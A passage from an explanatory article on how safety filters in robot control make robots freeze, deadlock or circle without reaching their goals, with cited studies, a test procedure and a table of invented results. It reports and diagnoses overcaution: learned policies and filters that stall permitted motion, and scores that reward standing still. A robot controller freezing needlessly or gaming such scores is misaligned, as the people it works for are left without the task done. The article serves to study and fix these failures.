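Reis and colleagues rotate V as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never lines up with the slope of h. They prove that this leaves no resting points on the edge, but the robot must be able to push in every direction. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, also object that the method assumes, without proof, that its optimisation problem has a solution. Their own version doesn't need this assumption. It removes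 all the resting points that these combined controllers can create away from obstacles, but only one type of those on the edge.

Training the controller behind the filter can help too. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, simulated a filtered robot from 512 starting points at a time and adjusted the controller and the filter's settings to bring the robot closer to its goal. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the original controller had three stable resting points. After training, only unstable ones remained, and every simulated run reached the goal. The method applies only to linear systems, and training cannot always remove the stable resting points. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a non-convex obstacle where such points remain under every controller that would reach the goal without a filter.

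Other methods add a constraint that makes the robot circulate around the obstacle. The version in *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives via Differentiable Optimization* (2024) requires engineers to compute the system's possible resting states in advance. Xue and Figueroa (2025), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, instead guide the robot along the obstacle's surface, and the 2026 version reports tests on a real wheeled robot. In one task, a person kept trying to block the robot's path, and in the other, it had to get out of a C-shaped enclosure. Two standard barrier filters prevented every collision in both tasks, but the robot never reached the goal. With two versions of the new filter, it reached the goal every time except in one of five attempts to leave the enclosure with one version.

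The wall robot's main problem is that it lacks a route around the wall. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) calls deadlocks inevitable for its method, which considers only the robot's immediate surroundings, and finds that modelling the exact shapes of robot and obstacles creates new kinds of deadlock. It recommends pairing the filter with a planner that knows the whole map. Such a planner would send the robot to the end of the wall first, and the filter would hardly have to intervene.

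### Moving without getting anywhere

A robot can also keep moving without reaching its goal, for example when its recovery policy repeatedly backs it away from the same parked cart. If it moves half a metre each way in a four-second cycle, it travels 15 metres in a minute and ends up where it started. Letting the recovery policy keep control for longer only lengthens the cycles, unless the task policy acts differently when it regains control.

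Barrier filters can cause endless motion without any switching. Xue and Figueroa use the term "dysfunctional circulation" for a robot that keeps moving close to an obstacle but can never get far enough away to reach its goal. Mestres and colleagues prove that a high enough rate rules out endless loops on a plane, but in three dimensions they construct a loop that persists for any choice of barrier function and rate.

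### Robots that block one another

Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor can block each other. Each robot's policy commands it to drive forward, and its safety filter removes the forward motion because stopping is the smallest safe change. Both robots then stay stopped unless one reverses. As with the driverless taxis in San Francisco, a test with one robot would not reveal the problem.

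Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, describe such a deadlock as a balance of forces that arises just as the robots are about to violate a safety limit. They developed a procedure that each robot can follow without central control, proved that it gets the robots to their goals, and tested it on small wheeled robots. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) breaks the symmetry between two robots by speeding one up and slowing the other down as little as possible.

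*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) lets engineers specify how much each robot yields to the others, and derives conditions that exclude deadlock. The controller may relax the safety condition slightly, so the method enlarges the safety margin to compensate. Some of this extra margin is unavoidable because the robots can brake only so hard. The paper tests the method only in simulation.

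### Danger on every path

In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd can stop because of where people might go. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that cautious predictions of where each person will walk can together cover every path the robot could take.

Suppose a row of people walks towards the robot, 1 metre apart. The robot treats everything within 0.25 metres of a person's centre as blocked, and adds 0.1 metres to that radius for each second it looks ahead. The predicted gap between two people who are t seconds away is then 0.5 − 0.2t metres, which shrinks to zero at 2.5 seconds. A robot 0.4 metres wide fits through only if it will reach them within half a second.

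Better predictions would solve this example, but not every case. If the people are 0.6 metres apart, the gap is only 10 centimetres even when the robot knows exactly where everyone intends to walk. A human pedestrian would keep going, because people usually make room for one another. The 2018 paper therefore concludes that the robot needs a model of how nearby people and robots jointly avoid collisions.

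*Frozone* (2020) predicts where the robot is likely to freeze and steers it away from that area. It does not assume that pedestrians will cooperate, and it is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. According to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid beyond a certain density unless people cooperate. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* states that remedies of this kind depend on reliable prediction, which is hardest in dense crowds.

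In dense-crowd tests, Zhang and colleagues measured freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot's speed was below a low threshold. Their learned policy froze in fewer than 1% of steps at every density. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance froze more often as the crowd grew, even though it had the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. As the number of pedestrians rose from 11 to 21, the share of its runs that reached the goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, below the learned policy's 86%.

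An agent that rarely freezes can still be unsafe. *TASC* (2026) reports a low rate of timeouts for its crowd-navigation robot, but also collisions in 17.4% of runs with ten pedestrians. The researchers attribute both results to the training, which rewarded forward motion and penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision. The simulated pedestrians also walked into the robot when it stopped, so waiting helped little. The researchers consider a brief stop a safer failure than a collision when the robot is among real people.

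### Scores that miss freezing

Many common scores cannot detect these failures. Recovery RL used the score (successes + 1)/(violations + 1). An agent that never moves scores 1, while one with 50 successes and 60 violations scores 51/61 = 0.84. A robot that completes 30 of 100 attempts safely and stalls in the rest scores 31, while one that completes 95 and crashes in three scores only 24. The first robot may be preferable if crashes are catastrophic, but the score does not show that it usually stalls.

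Violations per step have a similar flaw, because a robot that waits adds steps without adding violations. Average completion times are misleading if they leave out unfinished runs. For example, a robot that completes the ten easiest of 100 runs in 20 seconds each and stalls in the other 90 averages 20 seconds.

Even direct measures of freezing can miss it. *HiCrowd* (2026) counts only the steps in which the robot's velocity reaches zero. After ten seconds, the wall robot is still creeping sideways at 3 millimetres per second, so it would not count as frozen. A speed threshold would count this robot as frozen, but would miss the one that drives back and forth behind the cart.

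The choice of test scenes also matters. In *TASC*, six of eight retrained policies stood still when there were no pedestrians, but all eight navigated normally with one or more, so testing only in crowds would have missed the problem.

### A test procedure

The test scenes should include an empty room, a wall across the direct route, a C-shaped obstacle, a crowd and, where relevant, several robots at once. For each scene, the tester records seven things:

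1. **Completion rate.** Each run gets a time limit, such as three times the straight-line travel time, which *HiCrowd* uses. Safe arrivals, arrivals after a violation, runs that a violation ended and runs that simply ran out of time are counted separately.
2. **Time to completion.** The median works well if unfinished runs count as the full time limit.
3. **Time stationary.** This is the share of time below a low speed, such as 5 centimetres per second. To catch oscillation, the tester also counts ten-second periods in which the remaining route got no shorter.
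4. **Override rate.** This is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action, along with the share of time those steps took up.
5. **Overrides just before a stall.** If the filter was active in the five seconds before the robot stopped, it may have caused the stall.
6. **Results with the filter removed.** These runs belong in simulation, because a policy that depends on its filter may crash without it.
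7. **The best known safe behaviour.** A person steering by hand or a planner with full information attempts the same runs. If that driver also has to wait, the robot's waiting is not freezing. The tester then checks how many of the driver's recorded actions the filter would have overridden.

Testing an agent without its safety filter helps show whether the filter is causing its failures. In Xue and Figueroa's simulated hospital, a planner that penalised collisions reached its goal in 15% of runs with a standard barrier filter and in only 5% without it, so the filter was not the main cause of the failures. The same planner reached its goal every time with their new filter, so a safe route existed.

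### What a high override rate reveals

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to choose both an action and how long to hold it. For a pendulum that had to stay upright, the holding time ranged from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds. The filter switched to a trusted backup controller for 0.05 seconds if it predicted that the pendulum would tilt more than 8.6 degrees. The trained agent held its actions for 0.396 seconds on average, and the filter overrode none of them.

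The researchers then fixed the holding time at 0.40 seconds and trained an agent to choose only the force. The filter overrode 80.6% of this agent's steps, and they concluded that the agent had in effect collapsed into the backup controller. The backup controller did make most of the decisions, but it was in charge for only about a third of the time, because each overridden step lasted 0.05 seconds instead of 0.40. These durations give an average step of 0.806 × 0.05 + 0.194 × 0.40 = 0.118 seconds, which matches the published figure.

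Anyone looking only at the safety score would have credited the agent with what the backup controller did. The pendulum did not stall, because the backup controller actively balances it. If a robot's fallback only brakes, a similar override rate could leave the robot barely moving.

The original agent worked behind the same filter without a single override, which indicates that the filter was not too strict. The override rate does not show this. The second agent had trouble because it had to hold every action for so long. This result comes from one training run, and the same change caused overrides in only 0.8% of steps on a simulated quadrotor and none on a cart with a pole.

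### Telling the two kinds of caution apart

The next table shows invented results for four robots that each tried to cross the same corridor 100 times. Robots A, B and D have the same filter, and C has a stricter one. A person steering by remote control crossed safely in 97 of 100 attempts and never crashed.

| Invented results | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe crossings with filter | 94 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
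| Time stationary | 4% | 85% | 80% | 79% |
| Steps overridden | 3% | 1% | 78% | 81% |
| Stalls with overrides just before | 50% | 3% | 97% | 98% |
| Safe crossings without filter | 88 | 13 | 93 | 10 |
| Crashes without filter | 11 | 1 | 2 | 88 |
| Driver's safe actions the filter would override | 1% | 1% | 60% | 1% |

A works well. B, C and D all stand still most of the time without crashing, but for different reasons.

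B's caution is in its task policy. It stands still even though the filter rarely overrides it, and removing the filter changes almost nothing. The engineers should look for a heavy penalty or bad early experience in training.

C's caution comes from its filter. The task policy crosses safely in 93 attempts without the filter, and the filter would override most of the safe driver's actions. The engineers should measure the robot's real braking distance and reduce the filter's margin.

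D has nearly the same override rate as C, but its filter would allow the safe driver's actions. D's task policy keeps heading into obstacles, like the robot at the wall, so loosening the filter would turn its stalls into crashes. D needs more training with the filter in place or a planner that gives it a route.

If C's task policy eventually stopped proposing to cross, its overrides would disappear, and its results would match B's in every row except the last. The engineers can check for this by looking at the override rate from early in training, or by training a new policy behind a less restrictive filter.

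One good set of results cannot rule out freezing. Even if a robot never stalls in 100 independent runs, its true stall rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Separate training runs can also differ widely. At one setting in Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, the override rate at the end of training averaged 15.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 percentage points. The engineers should therefore repeat the whole test on several separately trained policies, and again whenever they change the filter.
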